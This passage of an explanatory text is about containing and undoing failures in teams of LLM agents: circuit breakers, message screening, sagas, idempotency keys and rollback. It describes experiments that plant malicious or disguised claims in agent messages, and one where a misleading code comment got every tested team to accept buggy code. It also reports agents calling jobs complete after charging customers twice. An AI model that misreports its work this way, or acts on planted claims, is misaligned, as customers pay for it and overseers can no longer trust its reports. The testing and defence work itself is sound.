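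## Keeping a failure from spreading

Tests can't reveal every fault, so a system also needs ways to limit the damage from the ones they miss. Containment is design that stops a failure in one part from reaching others. It differs from prevention, which removes the fault, and from recovery, which repairs the damage. In the gift-card case, correcting the outdated comment would have been prevention, and restoring the old code was part of recovery. Containment would have kept the coder's mistake away from the live shop, or at least from most customers.

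### Why Perrow thought some accidents inevitable

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents no matter how many safeguards their engineers add. He developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

Perrow's argument rests on two properties of systems, complex interactions and tight coupling. When interactions are complex, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or understand at the time. Tight coupling means that processes run fast, nobody can pause them, and operators can't isolate a failed part. In a system with both properties, several small failures will sooner or later combine in a way nobody could foresee, leaving operators no time to work out what is happening. Perrow called this a system accident. He considered such accidents inevitable,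 but not necessarily frequent.

*normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a collection of excerpts from the book, describes a tanker that grazed a sunken wreck near New Orleans. Some charts showed the wreck in the wrong place and deeper than it was. Oil seeped through the gash into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The crew fought the fire with water, which spread the oil. Nobody had designed a connection between the tank and the engine room. The outdated comment connected the coder and the tester in a similar way, and a diagram of the team's messages wouldn't have shown that connection.

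Perrow doubted that more safeguards would help, because each one adds parts that can interact with the others. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) retell one of his examples in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Engineers had installed a piece of zirconium in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature. In 1966, it broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

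### The reply from high-reliability research

Other researchers replied with apparent counterexamples, which they called high-reliability organisations. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams, and found very few accidents despite the hazardous work. They credited four habits: agreeing on safety as a goal alongside performance, maintaining a culture of reliability that combines central and local decisions, learning from near misses, and building in plenty of redundancy.

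Dulac and colleagues, who criticise both camps, think these examples support Perrow. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it, dividing the sky into sectors with strictly limited hand-overs and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Perrow himself said that better organisation and technology had reduced both the complexity and the coupling of air traffic control.

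The high-reliability researchers also wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which means they should rarely face interactions that nobody understands. Nobody who runs language models understands them that well. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that in high-risk uses, people and AI together must function as a high-reliability organisation. The habits of these organisations may well help, but companies would have to practise them without the same technical knowledge.

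Dulac and colleagues also object, seemingly rightly, that Perrow considered redundancy as the only engineering remedy, although engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. Engineers also don't have to foresee every cause of an accident, just as lifeboats help no matter why a ship sinks.

### How tightly coupled are agent teams?

Perrow's signs of tight coupling include steps that can't wait, a fixed order, only one way to reach the goal, little slack, and no substitutes except those planned in advance. A chemical plant may have all of these, but the five-agent software team has few of them by nature. Unfinished code can wait overnight, the reviewer can start before the tester has finished, and a person can take over from the deployer.

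The team becomes tightly coupled if its developers let every approval trigger a release within seconds, run all five agents on one account and keep no spare capacity. They could reverse each of these choices. Developers have less freedom with agents that trade shares or balance a power grid, because conditions in the market or the grid determine how quickly the agents must act.

Complexity is harder to remove, since agents exchange free text and any sentence might change what the agent that reads it does. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an argument by Maas (2018) that AI systems are prone to normal accidents because of their complexity, opacity and speed, as well as competing goals and races between developers. It suggests making AI more interpretable and limiting its speed, autonomy and integration into important functions. These limits mostly loosen coupling, and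 they remove some of what companies want from agents. A ten-minute wait before each release slows every release and helps only if a person or program uses the time to check.

### Separate permissions and budgets

Suppose the team's provider allows 100 model requests a minute, and the tester gets stuck in a loop that uses all of them. The other four agents stop, although nothing is wrong with them. If each agent has its own limit of 20 requests, only the tester stalls. Engineers call such a partition a bulkhead, after the walls that divide a ship's hull. The disadvantage is that the coder can't use the tester's spare requests on a busy day.

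Permissions work the same way. A coding agent that can write only to its own copy of the code can't delete customers' orders, even if it is acting on false information.

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) classifies failures by the boundary where isolation first breaks: between user and agent, an agent and its tools, an agent and the environment where its actions run, one agent and another, or the system and the outside world. Permissions and budgets mostly protect the boundaries around tools and execution. They wouldn't have stopped the gift-card bug, because every agent did only what its role allowed and the error passed between agents as ordinary work.

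### Circuit breakers and fluent wrong answers

A circuit breaker is a small program that sits between a caller and a component it depends on, and cuts the connection when the component seems to be failing. Suppose the tester relies on a test copy of the payment service. The breaker has three states:

- Closed: this is the normal state. As in an electrical circuit, "closed" means that things flow. The breaker passes on every call and counts the failures.
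- Open: if, say, five of the last ten calls time out, the breaker refuses all calls for the next minute. The tester gets an error immediately and can do other work instead of waiting.
- Half-open: after the minute, the breaker lets one trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If the call fails, the breaker opens for another minute.

This breaker counts timeouts, so it wouldn't have reacted to the gift-card bug, where the coder replied on time and in the right format. Wrong replies harmed every model in *Beyond Perfect Teammates* more than missing ones did, so a timeout breaker catches only the less harmful kind of failure.

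Instead of a timeout, the breaker could use the share of the coder's changes that the reviewer rejects. Suppose the reviewer normally rejects 10% of changes, and the breaker opens when at least five of the last ten were rejected. If rejections are independent, a healthy coder would trip the breaker in about 0.2% of batches of ten, and a coder with a 60% rejection rate would trip it in about 83%. But this signal depends on the reviewer's judgment, and the reviewer approved the gift-card code.

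A better signal comes from outside the chain of agents that may share the mistake. The shop could compare the amount each customer pays with the value printed on the card, and stop releases and gift-card sales after the first mismatch. But this check is very specific, and somebody has to think of it. It also catches the mistake only after a sale, whereas a timeout occurs before anyone has used the result.

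The half-open state needs a change too. A network outage may end while the breaker waits, but a false claim will stay in the coder's context. Before the trial, somebody has to correct the source of the claim and clear the context. The trial should be a task with a known answer, such as selling a twenty-dollar card in a test shop.

### Hand-overs, hourly limits and staged release

A check at a hand-over point holds work back until the work passes. In the system that Vijayaraghavan and colleagues built at their company, Isotopes AI, critics can veto work at several stages, and the team sets the acceptance criteria before the work starts. If a critic rejects something, the agents retry it without changing the whole plan. The company puts the overhead at 38.6%.

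Their paper also explains why a parent agent that only combines results can miss a conflict. If one worker assumes that the financial year ends in December and another assumes March, the parent receives both sets of figures but not the assumptions behind them. A hand-over check would need the assumptions as well as the figures. In the gift-card team, such a check could have required the coder to state the unit it used and where it had read about it.

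Limits on actions per hour slow the damage from bad work that passes every check. If the shop sells at most 50 gift cards an hour, and each twenty-dollar card sold for twenty cents loses $19.80, the shop can lose at most $990 an hour. The total still depends on how soon somebody notices, and over three days it could reach about $71,000. The limit also turns away real customers in the week before Christmas, unless a person raises it in time.

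A staged release limits the share of customers that a failure can reach, but each stage has to last long enough for the failure to occur. If the shop has 10,000 customers a day and shows the new version to 1% of them first, 100 people see it each day. If one customer in 50 buys a gift card, there is a 13% chance that none of the 100 does so on the first day, in which case a one-day stage would end with no failures recorded. After two days, the chance that nobody has bought one is under 2%.

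### A layer that screens messages

Xie and colleagues built a more general check for hand-overs. Their software sits between the agents and reads every message before delivery, without changing who talks to whom. It works in four steps:

1. It splits the message into single claims and compares each one with a record of claims it has already confirmed.
2. It sorts the claims. A claim that follows from the record is confirmed and goes through. A claim that conflicts with the record is contradicted. Everything else is unknown.
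3. What happens to unknown claims depends on the mode. The fast mode delivers them with a warning label and keeps them out of the record. The balanced mode looks for outside evidence if they come from an influential agent, such as a coordinator. The strict mode does so for all of them.
4. If any claim is contradicted, the software holds back the message and returns it to the sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of retries, it drops claims that are still contradicted and delivers unresolved ones with a high-risk label.

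The researchers planted one malicious claim per run and counted how often it stayed out of the final result. They compared the layer with self-checking, in which each agent reviews its own message, and with two existing defences. AGrail replaces suspicious messages with a placeholder, and a control-flow guard checks whether one agent may hand over to another. These are averages over three kinds of task:

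| Defence | Claim kept out of the result | Claim kept out and task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Screening, strict | 94% | 93% |
| Screening, balanced | 93% | 91% |
| Screening, fast | 89% | 88% |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% |
| Self-checking | 32% | 32% |

The right-hand column matters because a filter that blocks everything would score 100% in the middle one. AGrail blocked most of the false claims but left few teams able to finish. The screening layer's blocking rarely ruined a task, lowering its score by only one or two points. Xie and colleagues don't report how often the layer blocks true claims, which an operator would need to know because nearly all messages in a normal week are harmless.

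The 89% is an average, and some settings were much worse. In the LangGraph framework, the fast mode kept the claim out of only 20% of runs on data-analysis tasks when the claim read like a cooperative instruction. The strict mode kept it out of 45% of runs on general-knowledge questions when it was disguised as a security warning. These disguised claims were probably harder to stop than most accidental errors, though, since plainly worded claims rarely reached the final result even without a defence.

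The protection takes a lot of time and tokens. A task took an average of 150 seconds and about 21,000 tokens in the fast mode, and 215 seconds and 56,000 tokens in the strict mode. In a separate comparison without any defence, the averages were 41 seconds and about 7,400 tokens. The strict mode uses 2.7 times as many tokens as the fast mode for a gain of five percentage points.

Detecting a false claim without blocking it did almost nothing to contain it. When Xie and colleagues let the software sort claims but not block them, the false claim stayed out of 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

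The accuracy of the sorting also depended on the model. On a small set of human-labelled claims, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrongly passed 20.5% of unsupported claims as confirmed, while a much smaller model built for comparing sentences wrongly passed 2.3%.

Whether the layer would have caught the gift-card error depends on what it accepts as evidence. If it looked up the payment function's documentation, it would have found the outdated comment and recorded "takes dollars" as confirmed. It would then have blocked a message from any agent that later reported the truth. The agents share the record of confirmed claims, so a mistake in it could mislead the whole team.

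### Faulty agents in different kinds of team

A team's structure also affects how far an error spreads. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six teams that ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's role description so that it made subtle mistakes or replaced part of its messages with errors. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams, where all agents talk to each other, and 23.7% in linear teams.

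This seems to contradict *When Messages Go Wrong*, in which flat teams did far better than hierarchical ones. The experiments differed in the kind of fault and in what the hierarchy did. In the hierarchical teams that Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested, a judge or critic saw several agents' answers to the same subtask, so it could notice a wrong one. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, the researchers disturbed messages, and flat teams gave missing evidence more routes to arrive. A company worried about bad work should probably have someone compare independent attempts, while one worried about lost messages needs extra routes.

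One case study closely resembles the gift-card bug. A team had noticed an error in some code, but it accepted the same code after the researchers added a comment saying the bug had been corrected. The trick worked on all six teams.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues then tried two remedies on the linear and flat teams. The Challenger is an addition to every agent's role description that allows it to question what it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads all messages and corrects them. In a linear team of three that wrote short programs, the scores were:

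| | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten role | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors put into messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The paper's abstract reports the recovery of up to 96.4% of errors, but that figure is the share of lost performance that the team regained in its best case. The rewritten role had lowered performance by 32.9 points, and both remedies together restored 31.7 of them. When errors were put into messages, the share was 93%.

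These are large gains from a simple change, and the Challenger alone achieved most of them. But the tasks were self-contained programming exercises that any of the agents could attempt, so another agent could recognize a wrong answer. An Inspector that had never read the payment function would have been no better able than the coder to spot a mistake.

### What a coordinator adds

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with and without a central coordinator across 260 combinations of model, task and structure. In its best-known result, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for agents that debated with each other and 4.4 times for agents with a central coordinator.

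The 17-fold amplification figure is an estimate, based on the text of the runs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not a count of wrong answers. The difference in results was far smaller. On average, a single agent completed 46.6% of tasks, independent agents 37.0% and centrally coordinated agents 46.3%. Independent agents therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and coordinated agents about equally often. The amplification measure also didn't significantly predict performance once the researchers had accounted for the other measures.

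"Amplification" is slightly misleading for the independent teams too. Their agents exchanged no messages, so one agent's error couldn't spread to another. A program joined their outputs without comparing them, so mistakes went straight into the result. A coordinator mainly adds a chance to catch them. For example, the rate of omitting earlier information was 8.3% with a coordinator and 24.1% without one.

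Coordinated teams needed almost four times as many turns as a single agent, and whether they did better depended on the task. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a coordinator raised the average score by 81%. On planning tasks, where each step depends on the last, it roughly halved the score. On software repairs, the closest match to the five-agent team, the coordinated teams scored 50.6% and a single agent scored 52.2%. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and stronger models may need coordination less.

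A coordinator that filters its workers' errors can also spread its own. In the experiments with an outdated notice, the notice reached every agent when it started at the hub but few when it started with a worker. Huang, Zhou and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction in MetaGPT, which scored 26.8 with a faulty coder and 22.0 with a faulty product manager, whose instructions the coder follows. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes the trade-off in Perrow's terms: centralising a system makes it less complex but more tightly coupled, and decentralising does the reverse.

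Whether a coordinator is worth having depends partly on how often it misunderstands the job. As an invented example, suppose four workers each produce one part of a job and get 10% of parts wrong, an average of 0.4 wrong parts per job. A coordinator that catches 80% of these errors lowers the average to 0.08. But if the coordinator misunderstands the job, all four parts are wrong. If that happens in 5% of jobs, the average rises to about 0.28. That is still better than 0.4, but most of the wrong parts are now in jobs that fail completely. If the coordinator misunderstands more than about 8% of jobs, the team would be better off without it.

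It may not always be best to give the coordinator the strongest model. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that, on web-research tasks, strong workers under a weaker coordinator did better than weak workers under a stronger one. But they measured accuracy in normal work, not what happens when the coordinator is wrong.

A team can also check the coordinator more closely than the workers. The balanced mode of the screening layer does this, and it came within about one percentage point of the strict mode while using 55% as many tokens. Another option is to have different agents assign work and approve it, as the gift-card team does with its planner and reviewer. This helps only if the reviewer sees the shop's original request. If it sees only the planner's version, it will approve code that carries out the planner's mistake.

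## Undoing, resuming and correcting an agent's work

Staged releases and hourly limits reduce the damage from a failure, but somebody still has to repair it. Recovery consists of four tasks:

1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Find where it began.
3. Return to a sound state.
4. Continue without making the same mistake again.

In the gift-card case, checking the shop's takings might reveal the problem. Somebody then has to trace it back through the tests and the code to the outdated comment. Restoring the old code fixes the price, but not the sales already made at twenty cents. If nobody corrects the comment, the coder will probably write the same bug the next time it works on payments.

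### Noticing the error

An agent's own report is an unreliable way to find out whether it has repeated an action. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, gave nine recent models office jobs such as billing customers and announcing software releases, while the services they used timed out or returned errors. In 90% of the runs in which an agent had done something twice, such as charging a customer, it reported the job as complete. The agent may have been unable to detect the repeat, since a delayed request can take effect after the agent's last check.

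Separate checks do better. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system that compares each result with requirements drawn from the user's request. In the paper's tests, the system caught 79% of the failed runs, and 12% of its alarms were false.

### Finding where it began

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error in a failed run as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. They collected 184 logs of failed runs, and three experts marked the responsible agent and the exact step in each. The labelling took 84 hours, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements. Language models did much worse on the same logs, at best naming the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

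Newer methods are more accurate but still usually miss the faulty step. In *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model draws a graph of which steps depended on which and picks a suspect step. The method then estimates how correcting that step or the steps connected to it would change the outcome. Averaged over six models, it found the exact step in 44.8% of short logs (about nine steps) and 20.7% of long ones (about 52 steps). The best earlier method in the comparison reached 32.3% and 16.7%.

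The models in that test date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the method is also given the correct final answer, which the operator of a live system rarely has. In October 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reported a method that identified the faulty step more accurately than the methods it was compared with, though every method tested was still much better at identifying the responsible agent than the step.

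This is difficult partly because a run may contain several mistakes, so even experts can disagree about which one was decisive. A larger collection, Who&When Pro, avoids some of this difficulty by starting from successful runs. Its creators inserted a known error into each run and kept the 12,326 cases in which the error turned success into failure (*ReCast*, 2026). Even then, some runs have more than one acceptable answer, according to *DeFA* (2026).

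A team undoing an agent's work doesn't need to find the exact step where the mistake happened, but it should go back too far rather than not far enough. If the mistake was at step 30, going back to step 20 means repeating ten good steps, while going back only to step 40 leaves the mistake in place.

The log may not contain the cause. The earliest mistake in the gift-card team's log is the coder's, but the comment had been wrong for months before the run started.

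### Checkpoints and transactions

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state, and a rollback returns the system to it. Checkpoints make a huge difference to long jobs. If each step succeeds with probability r and every failure sends the agent back to the start, the average number of steps it needs to get n right in a row is

(1/rⁿ − 1) ÷ (1 − r)

With checkpoints, the agent only has to repeat the stretch since the last one. If r is 99%, the averages are:

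| Checkpoints | 100-step job | 1,000-step job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 173 steps | 2.3 million steps |
| Every 10 steps | 106 steps | 1,057 steps |
| Every step | 101 steps | 1,010 steps |

This assumes that the agent notices each failure immediately and that attempts are independent. If the agent takes 15 steps to notice an error and saves a checkpoint every ten steps, the latest one or two checkpoints already contain it, so the system has to keep older ones as well.

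Databases also use transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect completely or not at all. When a customer moves $20 from an account to a gift card, the database updates both balances or neither. It usually locks the records until the transaction ends, so nobody else can use a half-finished result.

Locks work well for changes that take milliseconds. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) deals with jobs that take hours or days, such as processing insurance claims. Locking records for that long makes other transactions wait and causes more deadlocks, in which transactions block each other because each needs a record that another has locked. In an analysis the paper cites, deadlock frequency grows with the fourth power of the number of records a transaction uses, so doubling that number makes deadlocks 16 times as frequent. Agents' jobs can be just as long, and an agent usually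 can't lock an airline's records anyway.

### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem's solution, the saga, splits a long job into short transactions T₁ to Tₙ that each take effect immediately. A compensating transaction C offsets each one if the job can't continue. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will happen:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

A compensation must undo the agent's action while keeping the changes others have made since. Suppose a flight had 100 bookings, the agent booked a seat, and five other people then booked seats. Cancelling the agent's seat must lower the count from 106 to 105. Restoring the original 100 would erase the other five bookings.

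#### A cancelled flight

Suppose an agent books a trip in three steps. It books a flight, then a hotel for the nights that fit the flight, and then a car at a discount for guests of that hotel. It records each booking number and how to cancel the booking. A week later, the airline cancels the flight. The agent then works backwards:

1. It cancels the car, while the hotel booking that justifies the discount still exists.
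2. It cancels the hotel.
3. It claims the refund for the flight.

If the agent cancelled the hotel first, the rental company might withdraw the discount and charge the full price before the agent cancelled the car. Undoing steps in reverse order is a safe default because a step can depend only on earlier ones.

The agent may not have to cancel everything. If another flight arrives the same evening, the agent can book it and keep the hotel and the car. Garcia-Molina and Salem call this forward recovery, as opposed to the backward recovery in the list.

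The original scheme treats a saga as finished once the last step succeeds, so it includes no compensation for that step. Here the last step was booking the car, and the airline cancelled afterwards, so the scheme has no compensation for cancelling the car. A travel agent's software should therefore keep a compensation for every step until the trip is over. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) explicitly covers finished transactions that later turn out to be mistakes for outside reasons.

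A compensation can also fail, for example if the hotel's website is down. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* recommends making each step of a compensation safe to repeat, so that the system can start it again. If a bug makes the compensation fail every time, Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest using a backup that is written differently or having a person fix the problem by hand. They say relying on people is "definitely not an elegant solution, but it is a practical one".

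#### Agents working in parallel

Rollback is harder when several agents work at once. Suppose the tester saves a checkpoint after reading the coder's new function, and the coder then returns to a state from before it wrote that function. The tester's checkpoint now refers to code that no longer exists, so the tester has to go back further, and so does any agent that used the tester's results, which is called a cascading rollback. Garcia-Molina and Salem's system handles this by logging which process started which, and then choosing a set of save-points that are consistent with each other. A team of agents would also have to log which agent read which messages, since any message can create a dependency.

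### Actions that are safe to repeat

When a request times out, the agent can't tell whether the request got lost or only the reply did. Trying again may charge a customer twice, but giving up may mean the customer never gets what they ordered. Repeated requests also add load to a service that may already be struggling.

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a card's balance to $20 is idempotent, but adding $20 to it isn't. A service can make almost any action idempotent by accepting a key, a unique label that the agent sends with the request. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the original result without repeating the action.

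An agent can instead check what happened before retrying. This works when the service has already carried out the request and only the reply got lost. In Li's tests, the strongest models, which had instructions to do everything exactly once, almost always checked first and duplicated an action in only 0.5% of such cases. Weaker models duplicated an action in 18%.

But Li also proves that checking can't always work. A request that has timed out may be lost for good, or it may just be slow and take effect in an hour. Until then, every check returns the same result in both cases, so an agent that eventually retries a lost request will also retry a slow one, and the customer will pay twice. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. The strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of the runs with a slow request.

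Keys solve this problem because the slow original and the retry carry the same label. When Li made every service accept keys, the overall share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when it retried. When software attached the keys automatically, the share of jobs done exactly once rose to 99%.

It seems wise to have software manage keys instead of the model, since some models handle them unreliably. In *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labelled a second, irrelevant key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

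#### When the connection fails

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, ran each task twice, once normally and once with a fault, and counted how often agents recovered on tasks they could otherwise do. For two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, on four multi-step jobs, the results depended heavily on when the fault struck:

| When the fault struck | Automatic retry | Check, then retry |
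|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 77% | 77% |
| Halfway through a change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the reply | 43% | 75% |

A half-finished change is the hardest case, because neither repeating the request nor leaving things alone is right. One job failed because an interrupted operation left behind a lock file that blocked every later attempt. Checking revealed that something was wrong but didn't remove the file.

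These results look worse than Li's. On the full set of 12 jobs, Gemini 3.8 Flash with automatic retry duplicated an action in 66% of trials in which only the reply got lost. Much of the difference may come from the retry program, which repeats a call without checking whether the first one worked. Li found that adding hidden retries of this kind cut the share of jobs done exactly once from 72% to 50%. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested a program that checks the outside state before allowing a retry, which significantly reduced duplicates in every setting.

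When Sah and colleagues made all 12 services recognise repeated requests, the recovery rate for the two commercial models rose from 33% to 97%. The service's design affected recovery more than anything the agent did. This is a problem for companies whose agents use services they don't control.

### Can someone undo it?

Sah and colleagues sort actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. For the agents in the running examples, the classes might look like this:

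| Action | Class | What recovery can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a private copy of the code | Reversible | Restores the old file exactly |
| Book a refundable hotel | Compensatable | Frees the room, perhaps for a fee |
| Email all customers | Irreversible | A second email can correct the first |
| Publish a password | Irreversible | A new password makes the old one useless, but can't recover data somebody has already copied |

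An action's reversibility class can change over time. A hotel booking may stop being refundable the day before arrival, and a deleted database can be recovered only while a backup exists. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) draws on a public specification and registry of these classes, which would let software look up an action before an agent takes it. But a fixed entry for "book hotel" would be wrong either before or after the refund deadline.

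#### Is autonomy safe where undo exists?

People often argue that an agent can act without approval as long as someone can undo its actions. This is appealing because the agent's error rate then seems to matter less. A coding agent that makes many mistakes in its own copy of the code does little harm, since one command restores the files.

Outside such a workspace, the argument needs further conditions. One is that somebody notices the mistake in time, because a nominally reversible action can become impossible to undo. Suppose the shop can void a wrongly priced gift card until the customer spends it, and each card has a 2% chance of being spent in any hour. The shop can still void 98% of the cards after one hour, but only 23% after three days.

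The record also has to be complete. To cancel the hotel booking, an agent needs to know that it made the booking, and it needs the booking number and the cancellation terms. If its connection dropped before the confirmation arrived, its log may show a failed attempt even though the booking went through.

The hardest condition to meet is that nobody outside has acted on the result. Korth and colleagues give the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The sale may already have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. The shop can refund the money, but it has to decide separately what to do about the order and the mailing list. Compensation guarantees only that the records end up consistent, not that everything is as if the sale had never happened. Li similarly writes that "a refunded double charge was still charged", and so counts duplicates even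 if they are later reversed.

So the argument holds for work that stays inside a space the operator controls, and weakens as more outsiders see the results. For bookings and payments, a company should ask how much an agent could do before somebody notices, and what it would cost to compensate for all of it. The company can also reduce the risk by having the agent take irreversible steps last. An agent that emails the itinerary only after all three bookings have succeeded won't have to retract it if the third one fails.

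### What a rollback leaves in the agent

Restoring a file doesn't remove a false claim from an agent's context, its saved notes or the messages it has sent to other agents. The coder may therefore put the same bug back after the deployer restores the old code.

Clearing the context creates the opposite problem, since the agent no longer has any sign of what went wrong. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a compromise in which the agent can request a rollback if it reports a lack of progress or a possible wrong assumption, and it has to give a concrete reason. The system then returns it to an earlier state with a lesson about the mistake. This should help if the diagnosis is right, but if it is wrong, the agent keeps a misleading lesson that should have been deleted.

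Rolling back an agent doesn't undo its effects on outside services either. If the agent is restored to a checkpoint from before the hotel booking, its context shows no booking, but the hotel still has the reservation. Sah and colleagues left checkpoints out of their main comparison partly because nobody can take a snapshot of another company's payment or cloud service. AgentRewind, a system Li describes, restores the agent's context and files but treats calls to outside services as irreversible. When the agent reaches such a call again, the system supplies the recorded reply instead of repeating the call.

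Recorded replies help only if the agent makes the same call again. An ordinary program restarted from the same state usually repeats the same steps, but a language model may choose a different hotel or word an email differently. Such changes can also defeat idempotency keys. Sah and colleagues computed each key from the task, the tool and the exact contents of the request, so a rerun that changed one word of an email would produce a new key, and the customer would get both versions. A key based on the purpose of the step, such as "confirmation email for order 512", would avoid this, as long as the agent is supposed to send only one.

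#### SagaLLM

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to teams of agents. The system keeps three records outside the models' contexts: the data the agents are working on, a log of each action with its reasons and its compensation, and a graph of which actions depend on which. If an action fails, the system uses the graph to work out which actions to compensate for and in what order. Separate agents with very short contexts check the results.

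SagaLLM was tested on planning problems in March 2025. In one, a family wants to eat Thanksgiving dinner at six, and somebody has to stay at home while the turkey is in the oven. Then a relative's flight is delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7 had produced a workable plan before the delay, but its new plan left the oven unattended, allowed half an hour for an hour's drive, cut the preparation time for the side dishes and moved dinner to 6:30, even though all of these constraints were still in its context. SagaLLM returned everyone to their last saved position, combined the old constraints with the new one and planned again.

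The example supports storing constraints outside the conversation. It is weaker evidence about undoing real work, because the tests involved a few planning puzzles and no actual bookings. The models are also old, and one of them, OpenAI's o1, kept to all the constraints even without SagaLLM, though it added half an hour for traffic that nobody had mentioned.

### Repairing only the affected part

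A full rollback throws away good work along with bad. Dittany, which Sun and colleagues published in October 2026, is designed to keep whatever is still valid. It lists the results a task requires, the conditions each must meet and how the results depend on each other. If a check fails, it searches for the smallest repair that would satisfy the condition.

In one example, a family of five wants a week's trip for at most $3,000. The agents choose lodging for $2,880 and transport for $720, so the total is $600 over budget. Each choice is valid on its own, so retrying either step wouldn't necessarily help. Dittany keeps the route and the transport and calculates that $2,280 is left for lodging. None of the places already found is both cheap enough and suitable for the family, so it adds a new search. The search finds lodging for $1,980, which brings the trip to $2,700.

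Sun and colleagues compared the system with other kinds of recovery on 30 open-source applications, with 300 tasks each:

| Method | Tasks correct | Tokens, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| No added recovery | 58.0% | 318 |
| Return to a checkpoint and rerun | 58.2% | 431 |
| Self-critique, then another attempt | 63.5% | 495 |
| Dittany | 84.8% | 375 |

Rolling back and rerunning used 36% more tokens and achieved almost nothing. An agent that fails because it lacks information will usually still lack that information after a rollback. This fits the earlier finding that a model's repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

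When Sun and colleagues let Dittany correct only the current step, its accuracy was 52.5%, lower than with no recovery at all. Accuracy was 69.2% when it could change only the remaining plan, and 84.8% when it could do both.

Dittany rescued 2,838 tasks that had failed without it, but 431 that had succeeded without it, about one in twelve, failed when it was used. The gains varied widely between applications. In a stock-analysis application, accuracy rose from 3% to 99%, mostly because the original agents had left out a required figure that Dittany could calculate. In the five applications built with LangGraph, self-critique did better than Dittany, at 86% against 77%.

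All the applications ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a fairly cheap model, with reasoning turned off, so a stronger model would probably leave less to repair. Dittany also needs requirements that it can state and check. These are easier to obtain than the record of a healthy run that REPA relied on, but outdated documentation could mislead Dittany as easily as a layer that screens messages.

### Can agents correct themselves?

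In 2023, researchers found that language models were poor at correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. Chang and Geng still treated this weakness as a basic limit in 2025. They attribute it partly to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which is unconvincing. The theorems concern what certain formal systems can prove, including about their own consistency, and don't prevent a model from detecting ordinary planning errors, such as allowing thirty minutes for an hour's drive.

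Sun and colleagues' 2026 comparison included a self-critique method, in which a model writes down what went wrong and then tries again, with whatever feedback the application provides. The method raised accuracy in 19 of the 30 applications and lowered it in 11. Accuracy fell from 87% to 27% in a travel application and from 70% to zero in a code-writing one. The model ran with its reasoning mode off, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the strongest models check their work as they reason.

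Stronger models correct some mistakes when they can find evidence. The strongest models in Li's study did so when a check could reveal the truth, and Claude Opus 5 usually did so when a colleague's reply was wrong. But when a check showed nothing because a request was still on its way, the strongest models in Li's study made the mistake more often than not.

An agent that has to correct itself may therefore need access to the right evidence more than another instruction to be careful. The coder could carefully reread the outdated comment and still miss the gift-card bug, which a single test purchase would reveal.

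## Retries and overload that outlast their cause

An agent that retries after a timeout risks performing the same action twice. The retry also adds work to a service that may have been slow because it was already overloaded. If enough clients retry, the service can stay overloaded long after the original problem has ended.

Engineers call an overload that outlasts its cause a metastable failure, a term from Bronson and colleagues' *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). Ordinary overload ends when demand falls, so a shop's website that slows down during a sale is fast again the next morning. In a metastable failure, the site would still be down then, even with a normal number of visitors. A cascade spreads from one component to others, whereas a metastable failure can be confined to a single service. The two can occur together.

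### Stable, vulnerable and failed

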